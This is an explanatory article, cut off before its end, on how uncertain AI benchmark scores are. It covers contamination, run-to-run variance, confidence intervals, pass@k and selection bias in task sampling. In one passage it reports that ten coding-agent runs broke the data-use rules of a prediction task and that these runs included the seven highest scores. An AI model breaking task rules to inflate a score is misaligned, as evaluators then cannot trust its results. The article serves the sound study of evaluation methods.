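# Uncertainty in AI capability scores: task quality, construct validity and random variation in outputs

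## What does a capability score claim, and why is it uncertain?

Researchers measure what an artificial intelligence (AI) system can do by giving it a set of tasks, marking its answers and reporting the share it got right. The tasks and the marking rule together make up a benchmark. Most readers take a score such as "82% on a reasoning benchmark" as evidence of how well the system reasons, including on tasks it has not yet been given. A capability in this sense is what a system can do across a whole class of tasks. Evaluators cannot observe it directly, so they infer it from scores, and the inference can fail in several places.

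Developers have mostly published only the score. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for comparing language models (AI systems that produce text), describes an evaluation as an experiment with a noisy result. It says the literature has largely treated that result as exact and reported it without an error bar. Jo and Wilson (2025), in *Position*, argue that a score is evidence of capability only under some theory of what being capable at the task means, and that evaluators usually leave that theory unstated. Even taking a plain average relies on such a theory, since it treats every task as equally informative about the ability.

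### From a score to an ability

Suppose a system attempts 100 reasoning tasks once each, and a person, a program or another language model marks 82 of the answers right. This result only records how those answers were graded.

Each attempt at a task is a run. Most current systems choose their words partly at random, so a second run of the same task under the same settings may end differently. A claim about how well the system does on these 100 tasks therefore also covers runs that never took place. It is a claim about the system's benchmark accuracy, which is its expected score on exactly the tasks in the test.

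Concluding that the system solves about 82% of problems *like these* is a stronger claim. It concerns generalized accuracy, the expected score on the wider population of tasks that the benchmark represents. NIST's *New Report*, in which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology introduced a statistical model for AI evaluations in February 2026, separates benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy because they need different calculations. If a system never varied its answers, one run through the 100 tasks would establish its benchmark accuracy as exactly 82%, but another 100 tasks of the same kind might give 76% or 87%. NIST accordingly finds wider intervals for generalized accuracy, and some pairs of systems differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

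A claim about how well a system reasons requires a further inference from its test score. Psychologists use the word construct for the ability that a test is meant to measure, defined independently of the test. If all 100 tasks are logic puzzles in a familiar format, a system might do well by recognizing the format. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) examines claims that an agent (a system that carries out multi-step tasks with tools) "achieves 82%" on a benchmark. Estimating capability from the raw score requires knowing how well the grading captures the intended ability. For five widely used configurations of agent benchmarks, nobody had assessed this in a form that the paper's model could quantify.

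Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) argue in *The Benchmarking Epistemology* that a measurement supports a conclusion only together with further assumptions, and that bolder conclusions need more of them. We can infer the expected score on the same kind of data from the observed score if the test data are plentiful, independent of the system, and drawn independently from one population. Extending the score to other benchmarks requires evidence that performance holds up when the data and the scoring metric change. A conclusion about the task in general, such as image classification or reasoning, also requires an argument that the benchmark captures what matters in that task.

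Freiesleben and Zezulka's main case is ImageNet, a benchmark in which programs sort photographs into 1,000 classes. In 2019, Benjamin Recht and colleagues rebuilt its test set, following the original collection method as closely as they could. Well-known models did about 11% to 14% worse on the new pictures, but their ranking hardly changed. Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that ImageNet scores are stronger evidence of which model is better than of how often a model errs on images in general.

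Claims about professional work go even further beyond what a score shows. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, points out that good evidence for each of two steps is not enough to support the whole argument, because the conclusion of one study may not be the starting point of the next. A benchmark may show that a language model answers legal questions well when given the relevant text. A law firm may show that its lawyers produce sound memos with a search tool built on that model. Both studies concern "legal work", but the second does not test whether the benchmark score predicted the quality of the memos. In Reynolds's real example, vendors advertised legal research tools as free of hallucination (invented content) based on how they had built them, but a later preregistered evaluation found hallucination on more than 17% of queries.

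### The DeepMind framework

In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (March 2026), Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a way to infer AI systems' abilities from their performance on tasks. They want to establish how far these systems are from artificial general intelligence (AGI) by comparing them with the range of human cognition, which they divide into ten faculties. Eight are building blocks: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowledge and control of one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning and inhibition. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, draw on several of these at once.

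Under the protocol, evaluators first test the system on a broad suite of tasks for each faculty. They then give the same tasks, under the same conditions, to a large sample of adults, who serve as the human baseline. Finally, they draw up a cognitive profile showing the percentage of these adults that the system outperforms on each faculty. The tasks should target particular abilities, vary in difficulty and format, and stay private, and an independent third party should audit both tasks and results. Much of this test material does not exist yet. In the company's announcement, *Measuring progress toward AGI*, Burnell and Kelly (2026) named learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition as the faculties with the largest gaps in testing, and opened a contest with $200,000 in prizes for new tests of them.

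Burnell and colleagues ask evaluators to quantify the uncertainty around every capability estimate, and list "at least three main sources" of it:

- **Task quality.** The quality of the prompts and the diversity of the tasks can strongly affect how informative the results are.
- **Construct validity.** A dataset may fail to isolate the faculty in its name. It may also suffer from contamination, the presence of test tasks or their answers in the system's training data.
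- **Stochasticity.** The same system may produce wildly different results when it repeats the same task, above all when the task is complex and has many steps.

The paper also describes a test that no longer measures the ability it was meant to measure. An evaluator wants to test memory for historical events but lets the system search the internet, so the score reflects the system's ability to search.

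Burnell and colleagues list three sources of uncertainty but give no formula for measuring or combining them. They mention one statistical technique, item response theory (a family of models that estimate a test-taker's ability and the difficulty of each task together), but only as a way to compute the faculty scores. They also had no finished method to borrow. In *Statistical Methods in Generative AI*, a review of the field, Dobriban (2025) found many techniques for particular evaluation problems but no comprehensive methodology that joined them.

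### Standard error and confidence interval

The best-understood part of the uncertainty comes from the limited number of tasks. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the tasks in a benchmark as random draws from a much larger, unseen population of tasks. A different draw would have given a different average. The standard error is the typical distance between the average one got and the value that unlimited data of the same kind would give. For n independent tasks with scores s, it is

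SE = √(Var(s) / n),

where Var(s) is the variance of the scores across tasks. If every answer is simply right or wrong and p is the share of right answers, this becomes

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n).

With 82 right answers out of 100, the score is 82% and its standard error is √(0.82 × 0.18 / 100) ≈ 0.038, or about 3.8 percentage points.

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score, here from about 74.5% to 89.5%. The 95% means that if many evaluators repeated the study with fresh tasks, about 95% of their intervals would contain the true value. Dobriban cites work by Bowyer and colleagues which found that such simple intervals can be inaccurate for tests of 100 tasks or fewer.

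The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks, so halving it takes four times as many tasks. In Miller's example, which uses invented systems on real benchmarks, the standard error is about 3 points on HumanEval, a programming test with 164 tasks, and 0.7 points on MATH, which has 5,000. A two-point lead on HumanEval would therefore be weak evidence that one system is better, though the same lead on MATH might be meaningful.

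### Random error and bias

All of this concerns random error, which raises the score in some repetitions of the study, lowers it in others, and averages out to zero. Bias, or systematic error, shifts the score in the same direction every time. A bathroom scale whose reading wobbles by half a kilo has random error, and one that always shows two kilos too many has bias. Averaging fifty weighings reduces the random error but leaves the bias unchanged.

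Contamination can bias a score upward. Dobriban notes that systems may score higher because they saw the test problems during training. Suppose a system solves 80% of new reasoning tasks, but a tenth of the benchmark's tasks leaked into its training data and it gets all of those right from memory. Its expected score is 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 100% = 82%, two points too high. The table below shows what an evaluator who observes exactly 82% would report for benchmarks of different sizes, each with a tenth of its tasks leaked.

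| Tasks | Standard error (points) | 95% interval | Bias (points) | Does the interval contain the true 80%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.8 | 74.5% to 89.5% | +2 | Yes |
| 400 | 1.9 | 78.2% to 85.8% | +2 | Yes |
| 2,500 | 0.8 | 80.5% to 83.5% | +2 | No |
| 10,000 | 0.4 | 81.2% to 82.8% | +2 | No |

Adding tasks reduces random error but not bias. The largest benchmark gives the most precise result, but its interval excludes the true value. A narrow interval is a good sign only if there are other reasons to think the bias is small compared with the interval's width.

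### Reliability and validity

Psychologists describe the quality of a test in terms of reliability and construct validity. Reliability is the degree to which a measurement would come out the same if repeated under equivalent conditions. Construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports reading the score as a measure of its construct. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), on the use of language models as graders, links random errors to reliability and systematic errors to validity.

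A test can do well on either reliability or validity and poorly on the other. The history test with internet access may be highly reliable, returning nearly the same score every time, while measuring almost nothing about memory. A grading program with a fixed rule will always give the same answer the same mark, but *Measurement Without Validity* observes that it is an open question whether such a rule captures the ability at all. The International Mathematical Olympiad has the opposite problem. Dobriban mentions it as one of the better sources of tasks for mathematical reasoning, since its organizers select new problems, but it has only six problems a year. If the grader marks each solution right or wrong, a single slip changes the score by almost 17 percentage points. Such poor reliability also limits validity, because a score that varies widely at random cannot track any ability closely.

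### Where the sources overlap

DeepMind's three sources of uncertainty overlap, so one cannot simply measure the error from each and add them up. An ambiguous prompt is a defect of task quality, but it may also change what the task measures, if success now depends on guessing what the author meant, and it may increase the variation between runs, if the system guesses differently each time. Contamination is just as hard to classify, because it can be accurately described in three ways. Burnell and colleagues treat it as a problem of construct validity. Freiesleben and Zezulka treat it as a violation of the independence between test data and system, which the inference requires even before it involves any construct. Dobriban treats it as a bias in the score.

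Scientists measuring physical quantities faced the same difficulty decades ago. The international guide to expressing measurement uncertainty, in its JCGM (2008) edition, warns that sources of uncertainty "are not necessarily independent". It groups them by how people estimate them, either from the statistics of repeated observations or from other information, such as experience and earlier studies. It avoids grouping them as random or systematic because an error that is random in one measurement can become systematic in another that uses its result.

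Jo and Wilson model a system's score on a task as the sum of its underlying level on that task, shifts caused by the phrasing, settings and surrounding context, and random error. An evaluator who uses only one phrasing gets the same phrasing shift on every run and cannot tell it from ability. If the evaluator tests the same system with ten phrasings, the shift appears as a spread in the results.

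An evaluator can reveal a suspected error by repeating or changing the relevant part of the evaluation. Repeated runs with everything else held fixed show how much the outputs vary at random. A fresh draw of tasks shows how much the score depended on the original selection. Rewriting the prompts reveals errors from wording, and giving the same answers to a different grader reveals errors from grading. To find contamination, an evaluator can use tasks that the system cannot have seen, such as ones written after its training ended. Checking whether a reasoning test measures reasoning requires comparing it with other evidence about reasoning. The interval leaves out any error that nobody has looked for in the right way. JCGM notes that, for physical instruments, an unrecognized systematic effect cannot be included in the evaluation of uncertainty but still contributes to the error.

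## How much do results change from run to run?

Variation between runs is the easiest of these errors to look for. Scores typically move by one or two percentage points on a benchmark of 500 programming tasks, by about six on a mathematics exam of 30 problems, and by more than ten on some benchmarks for agents. Two systems with the same average score can also vary by quite different amounts between runs, and it is then debatable which is more capable.

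### Why one system gives different answers

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. Raising a setting called the temperature gives unlikely tokens a better chance of being picked. At temperature zero, the software always picks the most probable token.

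Runs can differ even at temperature zero, which ought to make them identical. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, found that coding agents' scores varied at this setting on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software problems. They attribute the variation partly to how servers do arithmetic. Computers round numbers, so the result of a long sum depends slightly on the order of the additions, which can change with the hardware and the number of other requests in the same batch. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a rounding difference can change which one the model picks.

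A single different token can then change the rest of the run, because the model computes each new token from all the text before it. In one pair of runs at temperature zero, the model Qwen3-32B had to add a method to Paginator, a component of the web framework Django. The runs were identical for 93 tokens and then differed in the phrasing of a plan. One run then searched a single file, inserted the code in the wrong place and failed, while the other searched a whole directory, found the right place and succeeded. For another model, DeepSWE-preview, the median point at which two runs first differed was the 5th token at its usual temperature and the 56th at temperature zero, which is very early in a long task.

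Such differences are more likely to change the outcome of a long task. Suppose a task takes 50 steps, all of which must succeed, and the system gets each step right 98% of the time, independently of the others. Its chance of completing the task is then 0.98^50, or about 36%. At 99% per step, the chance is about 61%. An evaluator who repeated any single step would nearly always see the same result, yet the whole task would succeed in some runs and fail in others. Real agents are less fragile than this because they can notice and repair mistakes. In *cua-speedrun* (2026), a study of the speed of agents that operate a desktop computer, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed one spreadsheet task in all five runs, although it needed seven batches of actions in one run and two in another.

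### Variance between tasks and between runs

Miller divides the variance of a score on one randomly chosen task, attempted once, into two parts:

Var(score) = between-task variance + run variance.

The between-task variance is Var(x), where x is a task's expected score over all possible runs. It reflects differences in difficulty. The run variance is E[σ²], the average across tasks of σ², which is the variance in a task's score when the system repeats it. If answers are either right or wrong, σ² = x(1 − x). This is zero for a task that the system always or never solves and peaks at 0.25 for a task that it solves half the time, so run variance comes mainly from borderline tasks.

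With n tasks and K runs of each, the average score has variance

Var(mean) = (Var(x) + E[σ²]/K) / n.

This variance applies to generalized accuracy. For benchmark accuracy, the tasks stay the same in every repetition, so only the term E[σ²]/(nK) remains.

Miller works through a benchmark whose tasks range evenly from impossible to certain, so that x is uniform between 0 and 1. The between-task variance is then 1/12. The run variance is the average of x(1 − x), which is 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6. A single run therefore has a total variance of 1/4, two-thirds of it from randomness in the outputs. K runs per task bring the total to 1/12 + 1/(6K), which is the one-run value multiplied by (1 + 2/K)/3. For 100 such tasks, this gives:

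| Runs per task | Variance relative to one run | Standard error for generalized accuracy (points) | Standard error for benchmark accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5.0 | 4.1 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 4.1 | 2.9 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 3.5 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 0.40 | 3.2 | 1.3 |
| Unlimited | 0.33 | 2.9 | 0 |

Four runs halve the variance for generalized accuracy, but no number of runs can bring its standard error below 2.9 points, because that much comes from the choice of tasks. An evaluator who cares about tasks beyond the benchmark should therefore soon spend the money on new tasks instead of more runs. The evaluator should also average each task's runs before computing the standard error across tasks. Treating ten runs of 100 tasks as 1,000 independent results would give a standard error of 1.6 points here, half the correct value.

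Repeated runs also help with comparisons. Miller calculates that, for 198 tasks of this kind, the smallest difference between two systems that an evaluator can reliably detect falls from 13.2 points with one run to 7.5 with ten. (The calculation uses a variance of 1/9, but its assumptions imply 1/12, which gives 12.9 and 6.8.) Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, estimated the variance from repeated runs and from the choice of tasks for many pairs of models, and found that run variance is usually larger when two models face the same tasks. Wang also warns against treating the spread of repeated scores as the total uncertainty, since it leaves out the choice of tasks.

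### Why a lower temperature is no cure

Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero to get rid of run variance. Suppose a model answers true-or-false tasks with a single token, and its chance of being right ranges evenly from 0 to 1 across tasks. At temperature zero it always gives its more likely answer, so it always succeeds on tasks where that chance was above one half and always fails on the others. Run variance falls from 1/6 to zero, but between-task variance rises from 1/12 to 1/4, so the total for a single run stays at 1/4. Repeated runs could have cut that total towards 1/12 at the original temperature, but they don't help at temperature zero.

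Setting the temperature to zero can also shift the average score. If the model's chances of answering each task correctly are spread evenly from 1/3 to 1, the expected score is 2/3 at the original temperature and 3/4 at zero, while the between-task variance grows about fivefold. The evaluator then measures a different system from the one people use. For short answers, Miller has a better remedy, which is to use the probability that the model assigns to the right token as the score. This removes run-to-run variance completely without changing the temperature, but it does not work when the model reasons at length before it answers.

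In practice, setting the temperature to zero can lower scores considerably while doing little to make them steadier. Bjarnason and colleagues tested three models, each in two scaffolds (the software that connects a model to its tools). DeepSWE-preview, in the simpler scaffold, solved 31.4% of the problems at its usual temperature and 20.4% at zero, with a standard deviation between runs of 1.0 point at both. The standard deviation did not fall in any of the six combinations. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) gave mathematics tests to nine small models and did find steadier scores at low temperatures, but the scores were also lower. Another option is to fix the random seed, the number from which the software generates its random draws. Wang notes that this keeps the average unbiased but calls it brittle because it works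 only for exactly the same model.

### What an average hides

Suppose system A always solves the same 80 of 100 tasks and never solves the other 20, while system B solves every task 80% of the time. Both average 80% with a total variance of 0.16, but the variance is entirely between tasks for A and entirely between runs for B. A single run of the benchmark cannot distinguish them, but eight runs can. If a task counts only when the system solves it in all eight runs, A still gets 80%, but B gets 0.8^8, or about 17%. If one success in eight is enough, A again gets 80% and B gets almost 100%.

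The difference matters to users. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) points out that failures on a fixed set of tasks allow targeted fixes. A's users can find the 20 tasks it fails and avoid using it for them, while B's users cannot predict which attempt will fail.

Two common measures capture these extremes. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k succeed, each averaged over tasks. An evaluator who has made m runs of a task, of which c succeeded, can estimate them by counting the possible selections of k runs:

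pass@k = 1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k) and pass^k = C(c, k) / C(m, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure that does not depend on a choice of k. For each task, it takes the success rate p and computes (2p − 1)², then averages over tasks. This equals 1 minus four times the run variance. A scores 1, as would a system that always failed, and B scores 0.36. With few runs, the measure overstates consistency because small samples understate the variance. At five runs per task, B would score about 0.49 on average. The measure also partly depends on accuracy, although the paper describes its reliability measures as independent of it. For example, a system that averages 97% cannot score below 0.88.

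NIST found a milder version of the same contrast in real data. The systems it tested averaged about 83% on two tests from the BIG-Bench Hard collection, "Penguins in a Table", which consists of word problems about small tables, and "Formal Fallacies", which requires judging whether arguments are logically valid. Using a mixed model, which estimates the two kinds of variance together, NIST found that the systems were more consistent on each table question than on each fallacy question, but that their performance varied more across the table questions than across the fallacy questions. "Penguins in a Table" is therefore closer to A's situation, and "Formal Fallacies" is closer to B's.

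Models with near-perfect average scores also give inconsistent answers. *Humanity’s First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them, grouped into families of four close variants. The best five of the 18 models tested got 96% to 98% right on a single try, and 100% of the families when one success in four was enough. Their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated runs and variants. The weakest model scored 80 points lower under this strict requirement than when one success in four was enough.

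Some of these gaps may come from differences in difficulty between the variants rather than from variation between runs. Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries. This selects for questions on which models are unstable, so the gaps probably overstate how unreliable models are on easy questions in general. Nearly three-quarters of the wrong answers involved visual perception, where longer reasoning helped much less than it did on text.

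### How large the spread is

Measurements of run-to-run variation from 2025 and 2026 come mostly from agent benchmarks and small mathematics tests. Bjarnason and colleagues ran each combination of model, scaffold and temperature ten times, for 60,000 attempts in all. *cua-speedrun* ran GPT-6 Astra repeatedly at its low reasoning setting on 50 desktop tasks from the OSWorld benchmark. *AgentLens* (2026), an evaluation of coding agents, did repeated runs with GLM-5.1, a mid-range model chosen because its results were likely to vary. *AgentSWE* (2026), in which coding agents build and improve other agents, measured one unchanged starting agent several times on each of five benchmarks.

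The most popular mathematics test is the AIME, an American school competition with 30 problems a year. *The Tell-Tale Norm* (2026) reports the spread of scores over eight runs. *Stepwise Think-Critique* (2025) and *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) report the spread of results that each combine several runs.

| Source | Test | Runs | Standard deviation (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bjarnason and colleagues | SWE-bench Verified, 500 tasks | 10 per configuration | 0.7 to 1.8 |
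| *cua-speedrun* | OSWorld, 50 tasks | 5 | 1.8 |
| *AgentLens* | 32 coding test points | 5 | 0.9 |
| *AgentSWE* | τ³, OSWorld, BrowseComp, TerminalBench, PinchBench | 4 on BrowseComp, 5 on the others | 4.5, 7.8, 10.4, 14.5, 20.8 |
| *The Tell-Tale Norm* | AIME | 8 | below 5 |
| *Stepwise Think-Critique* | AIME 2024 | 16 evaluations of 8 runs each | about 2 to 6 |
| *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* | AIME 2024 | averages of 16, 32 and 64 runs | 1.8, 1.2, 0.7 |

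The number of tasks explains much of the pattern. If difficulty is spread uniformly, as in Miller's example, a single run's score has a standard deviation of √(1/(6n)), which is 1.8 points for 500 tasks and 7.5 points for 30. The averages in *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* imply a standard deviation of roughly 6 to 7 points for a single run on the AIME, where each problem is worth 3.3 points. At 7 points per run, two averages of five runs each will often differ by 4 points by chance. The *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025) attributes the conflicting AIME 2025 scores that different evaluators have published for the same models to this kind of variation.

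Hochlehnert and colleagues report still larger figures, with standard deviations of 5 to 15 points over 20 runs and the greatest instability on the AIME and the 40-problem AMC. The upper end is hard to accept as a standard deviation, which cannot exceed √(0.25/30), or 9.1 points, for 30 right-or-wrong answers that vary independently. Fifteen points is more plausible as the gap between the best and worst runs. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten runs for tests of this size. They also ran the same models on five computer clusters and found that AIME scores changed by up to 8%. Repeating every run on one cluster would not reveal this difference.

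Run-to-run variation also depends on how many tasks a system solves only some of the time. If success probabilities were spread evenly from 0 to 100%, a 50-task test would have a standard deviation of 5.8 points. GPT-6 Astra's was only 1.8, because it fully solved 42 of the 50 tasks in all five runs, two in four runs and six in none. It fell short on those two tasks in the same run, which scored 87.6%, while the other four runs each scored 91.6%. GLM-5.1 was much less steady in *AgentLens*, where it passed 15 of the 32 test points every time, failed one every time and had mixed results on the other 16. Its overall score, which combines several measures, still moved by less than a point because gains on some tasks offset losses on others. A steady overall score is therefore weak evidence that a system is steady on each task.

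The very large standard deviations in *AgentSWE* should be read with some caution, because four or five runs give only a rough estimate. If scores follow a normal distribution, the 95% confidence interval from five runs extends from 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate. For PinchBench, that is about 12 to 60 points. Even a standard deviation of 12 points would be large enough to hide most of the differences that developers report between systems.

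People who use an agent for one job don't have other tasks to average out the variation between runs. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, a Qwen model scored 0.80 on an expense-reimbursement task in one run and 0.10 in another, while a Doubao model scored 0.10 in all three of its runs. For *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) asked three coding agents, each with two models, to improve a program that predicts flight delays, and ran each pairing 52 times. They scored the programs by AUC, the probability that a program ranks a late flight above a punctual one. Scores typically varied slightly more between runs of the same pairing (a standard deviation of 0.0107) than between the averages of the six pairings (a spread of 0.0095).

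### Average, best or worst performance

With the more elaborate of its two scaffolds, DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of SWE-bench Verified problems on an average attempt. It solved 52.9% at least once in five attempts, but only 15.5% in all five. Each of these numbers is a reasonable measure of how much of the benchmark the system can do.

The best of several attempts is the relevant figure when failures have little consequence and somebody can recognize a success. A person who wants to misuse a system may be able to retry until it works, so an average would understate the danger. Retrying can also help legitimate users. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka found that choosing the best of three programs on a separate set of flights raised the median AUC by 0.0081 over a single attempt, after they excluded runs that broke the rules on using data. Only ten of the 312 runs broke the rules, but they included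 the seven highest scores.

But best performance is too lenient a definition of capability. On multiple-choice questions with four options, pure guessing gives at least one right answer in eight tries on 90% of the questions. More tries push this figure towards 100% without any change in the system's knowledge.

The case for reporting worst-case performance is strongest when a system works unsupervised. Princeton University's comment notes that an agent with 90% accuracy may be good enough to assist a person who checks its work but still be inadequate for full automation. For similar reasons, Kelly and colleagues argue that evaluators should measure a "reliability floor" as well as the ceiling. But the floor depends on the number of attempts. System B's rate of succeeding on every attempt falls from 80% with one attempt to 17% with eight and 1% with twenty, and the rate for any system with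 some chance of failing each task will approach zero as attempts increase. A claim about best or worst performance therefore has a definite meaning only if the evaluator states the number of attempts, k.

Rabanser and colleagues avoid the choice by treating reliability as a separate property from capability. In their tests of 15 models on two benchmarks, accuracy rose with newer releases, but overall reliability, which also covers robustness and a model's ability to predict its own failures, improved only slightly. This separation is useful because it lets the average keep its usual role as the measure of capability. The expected average does not change with the number of runs, and benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy are both averages of this kind. The average should be the default estimate of capability, provided that the evaluator also publishes how many times the system solved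 each task and in how many runs. Readers with a different purpose can use those counts to calculate pass@k or pass^k for any k up to the number of runs.

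## How much does the choice of tasks matter?

Repeated runs show how consistently a system performs on the tasks in a test, but not how well it would do on other tasks. Part of that uncertainty comes from which tasks happened to be included, and evaluators can estimate this part from existing results. The rest comes from how the test's developers found, wrote and filtered the tasks, and it can be much larger than the error bar calculated from those results.

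### The fixed test and the wider population

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), the full report behind NIST's announcement, tested 22 language models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite (knowledge questions in several languages). Evaluators often report a single average without saying whether it estimates accuracy on exactly these tasks (benchmark accuracy) or on the wider population of tasks (generalized accuracy). The report finds that the usual standard error, √(Var(s)/n), gives valid intervals for generalized accuracy but intervals that are much too wide for benchmark accuracy.

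The intervals are too wide because the formula includes between-task variance, which adds no uncertainty when the tasks stay the same. For a system that always solves the same 80 of 100 tasks, the formula gives a standard error of 4 points, although the system's accuracy on the benchmark is exactly 80%.

Two systems can therefore differ in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Suppose that on a benchmark of 100 tasks, system A always solves the same 80 and system C always solves the same 74. Both solve 64 of the tasks, A alone solves 16 and C alone solves 10. A's six-point lead in benchmark accuracy is certain, because repeating the test would give the same result. The lead could still change on a new set of 100 tasks, which might contain more of the kind that only C solves. Across such sets, the standard error of the lead is √((0.16 + 0.10 − 0.06²)/100), or 5.1 points. The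 95% interval for the difference in generalized accuracy runs from about −4 to +16 points, so A may not be better than C.

Benchmark accuracy is enough for a buyer whose whole workload is in the test. Any claim about an ability such as reasoning needs at least generalized accuracy, reported with its wider uncertainty interval.

### Luck at the top of a leaderboard

Sampling error distorts results most when someone picks the highest of many scores. If ten systems would each solve 70% of an unlimited supply of tasks, each system's score on a 50-task test would have a standard error of 6.5 percentage points. If their errors were independent, the highest of the ten scores would average about 80%. Real systems attempt the same tasks, so they share some of the error, which makes the overestimate smaller.

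Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated this excess for the leaders of 14 benchmarks. They drew many random samples of each benchmark's tasks, found the leader in each sample, and measured how far its score in the sample exceeded its score on the whole benchmark. They then rescaled the result to the full number of tasks. The estimates range from 0.09 points on WildBench (988 tasks) to 3.86 points on the instruction-following part of LiveBench (50 tasks). Correcting for the excess lowers the two tied leaders on SWE-bench Verified from 79.2% to 78.3%.

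As a check, Xu and colleagues split each benchmark in half at random, chose the leader on one half and scored it on the other. The leader's score fell by 2.38 points on average across benchmarks. Their correction removed most of this inflation, leaving a gap of 0.73 points. Halving the inflation by enlarging the test takes about four times as many tasks.

An evaluator with a small budget can also choose the tasks instead of drawing them at random. *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?* (2025) estimated the smallest difference in ability that small samples from MMLU-Pro, a large multiple-choice test, can detect. The smallest detectable difference was about 6.6 points with 50 random tasks and 4.4 with 100. It was about 4.0 with 50 tasks picked by Anchor Points, a method that selects tasks to represent the rest. These estimates are uncertain by roughly a point, but well-chosen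 tasks seem to detect differences about as well as twice as many random ones. This result applies to reproducing MMLU-Pro scores and isn't evidence about tasks outside that test.

### Where tasks really come from

All the intervals for generalized accuracy assume that the tasks are a random draw from a population. Few benchmark developers draw tasks this way. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, had 29 experts review 445 articles that presented language-model benchmarks at leading conferences up to 2024. Only 7.0% of the benchmarks relied on random sampling alone, and 17.1% used it for at least some of their tasks. Another 12.3% took all their tasks from readily available datasets. Developers wrote at least some new tasks by hand for 43.3% of the benchmarks and reused tasks from existing benchmarks for 42.6%.

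A convenient source of tasks can differ from the intended population of tasks in ways that are easy to overlook. Bean and colleagues give the example of the AIME, a mathematics exam that forbids calculators. Its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic simple, so a system's score would not predict how well it handles the same mathematics with larger numbers, which language models struggle with. SWE-bench Verified is similarly limited because its 500 problems come from just 12 software repositories.

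Filtering tasks for difficulty moves them further from a random sample. Humanity's Last Exam is a test of 2,500 expert-written questions. Every candidate question was tried on leading models and rejected if an AI system could answer it, as the University of Sydney's *AI is failing Humanity's Last Exam* (2026) explains. GPT-4o scored 2.7% when the exam was released in early 2025. Because the questions were selected from those that models of the time failed, that score does not estimate how often GPT-4o failed expert questions in general. By February 2026 the top score was 48.4%, according to Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam*. Much of the rise must be real progress, but the exam also wasn't filtered to remove questions that the newer models could answer.

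A simple calculation shows how large this effect can be. Suppose a model's chance of solving a question ranges evenly from 0 to 1 across a large pool, so that it solves half the pool on average. A benchmark's authors keep only the questions that this model fails in one run. In a second run, it solves a third of those questions, because some of its failures were bad luck. A second model also solves half the pool, but its strengths are unrelated to the first model's, so it solves half of the questions that were kept. The two models are equally capable on the full pool, but their scores now differ by 17 points, only because the authors used one of them as the filter.

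*Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next (2026)* used Claude Haiku 4.5 to filter out multiple-choice law questions that a model could answer without seeing the question. On the filtered set, Haiku chose the right option only 20.4% of the time when the question was hidden. GPT-5.6, which was not used in the filtering, still got 51.5% of the same questions right from the options alone. The paper also reports signs that the remaining questions reflect Haiku's particular weaknesses, but that pattern rests on twelve data points and depends heavily on one of them.

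### What the interval means when the draw is not random

For such tests, the usual interval still shows only how much the score would vary if the same people produced a new set of tasks using the same sources and filters. GPT-4o's score on Humanity's Last Exam is 2.7%, with an interval of about 0.6 points on either side, which is a precise estimate for a very unusual population of tasks.

Even the narrower reading assumes that someone could repeat the procedure and get the same kind of tasks. The rebuilt ImageNet test suggests that this is hard. It was built by carefully copying the original method, yet well-known models scored 11 to 14 percentage points lower on it than on the original. The standard error on a test of 10,000 pictures is at most half a point, so the drop was more than twenty times the standard error that an evaluator would have reported.

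An evaluator can't correct for this with a formula, because the results contain no information about tasks that the procedure never produces. The best remedy is to define the space of tasks first and then sample from it, either at random or from each of its parts in turn, as Bean and colleagues recommend. They add that a small test built this way can support better conclusions than a large one. Where such sampling is impossible, the evaluator should at least name the population that the interval covers, for example "problems from these 12 repositories".

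### Related tasks carry less information

Even tasks from the right population may not be independent. Reading tests often ask several questions about one passage, and a system that misunderstands the passage may get all of them wrong. An evaluator therefore learns less from ten questions about one passage than from ten questions about ten different passages. Statisticians call each group of related tasks a cluster.

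Miller recommends the clustered standard error, a technique from the social sciences. Write s_ic for the score on task i in cluster c, s̄ for the overall average and SE for the usual standard error. Then

SE_clustered = √(SE² + (1/n²) Σ_c Σ_i Σ_{j≠i} (s_ic − s̄)(s_jc − s̄)).

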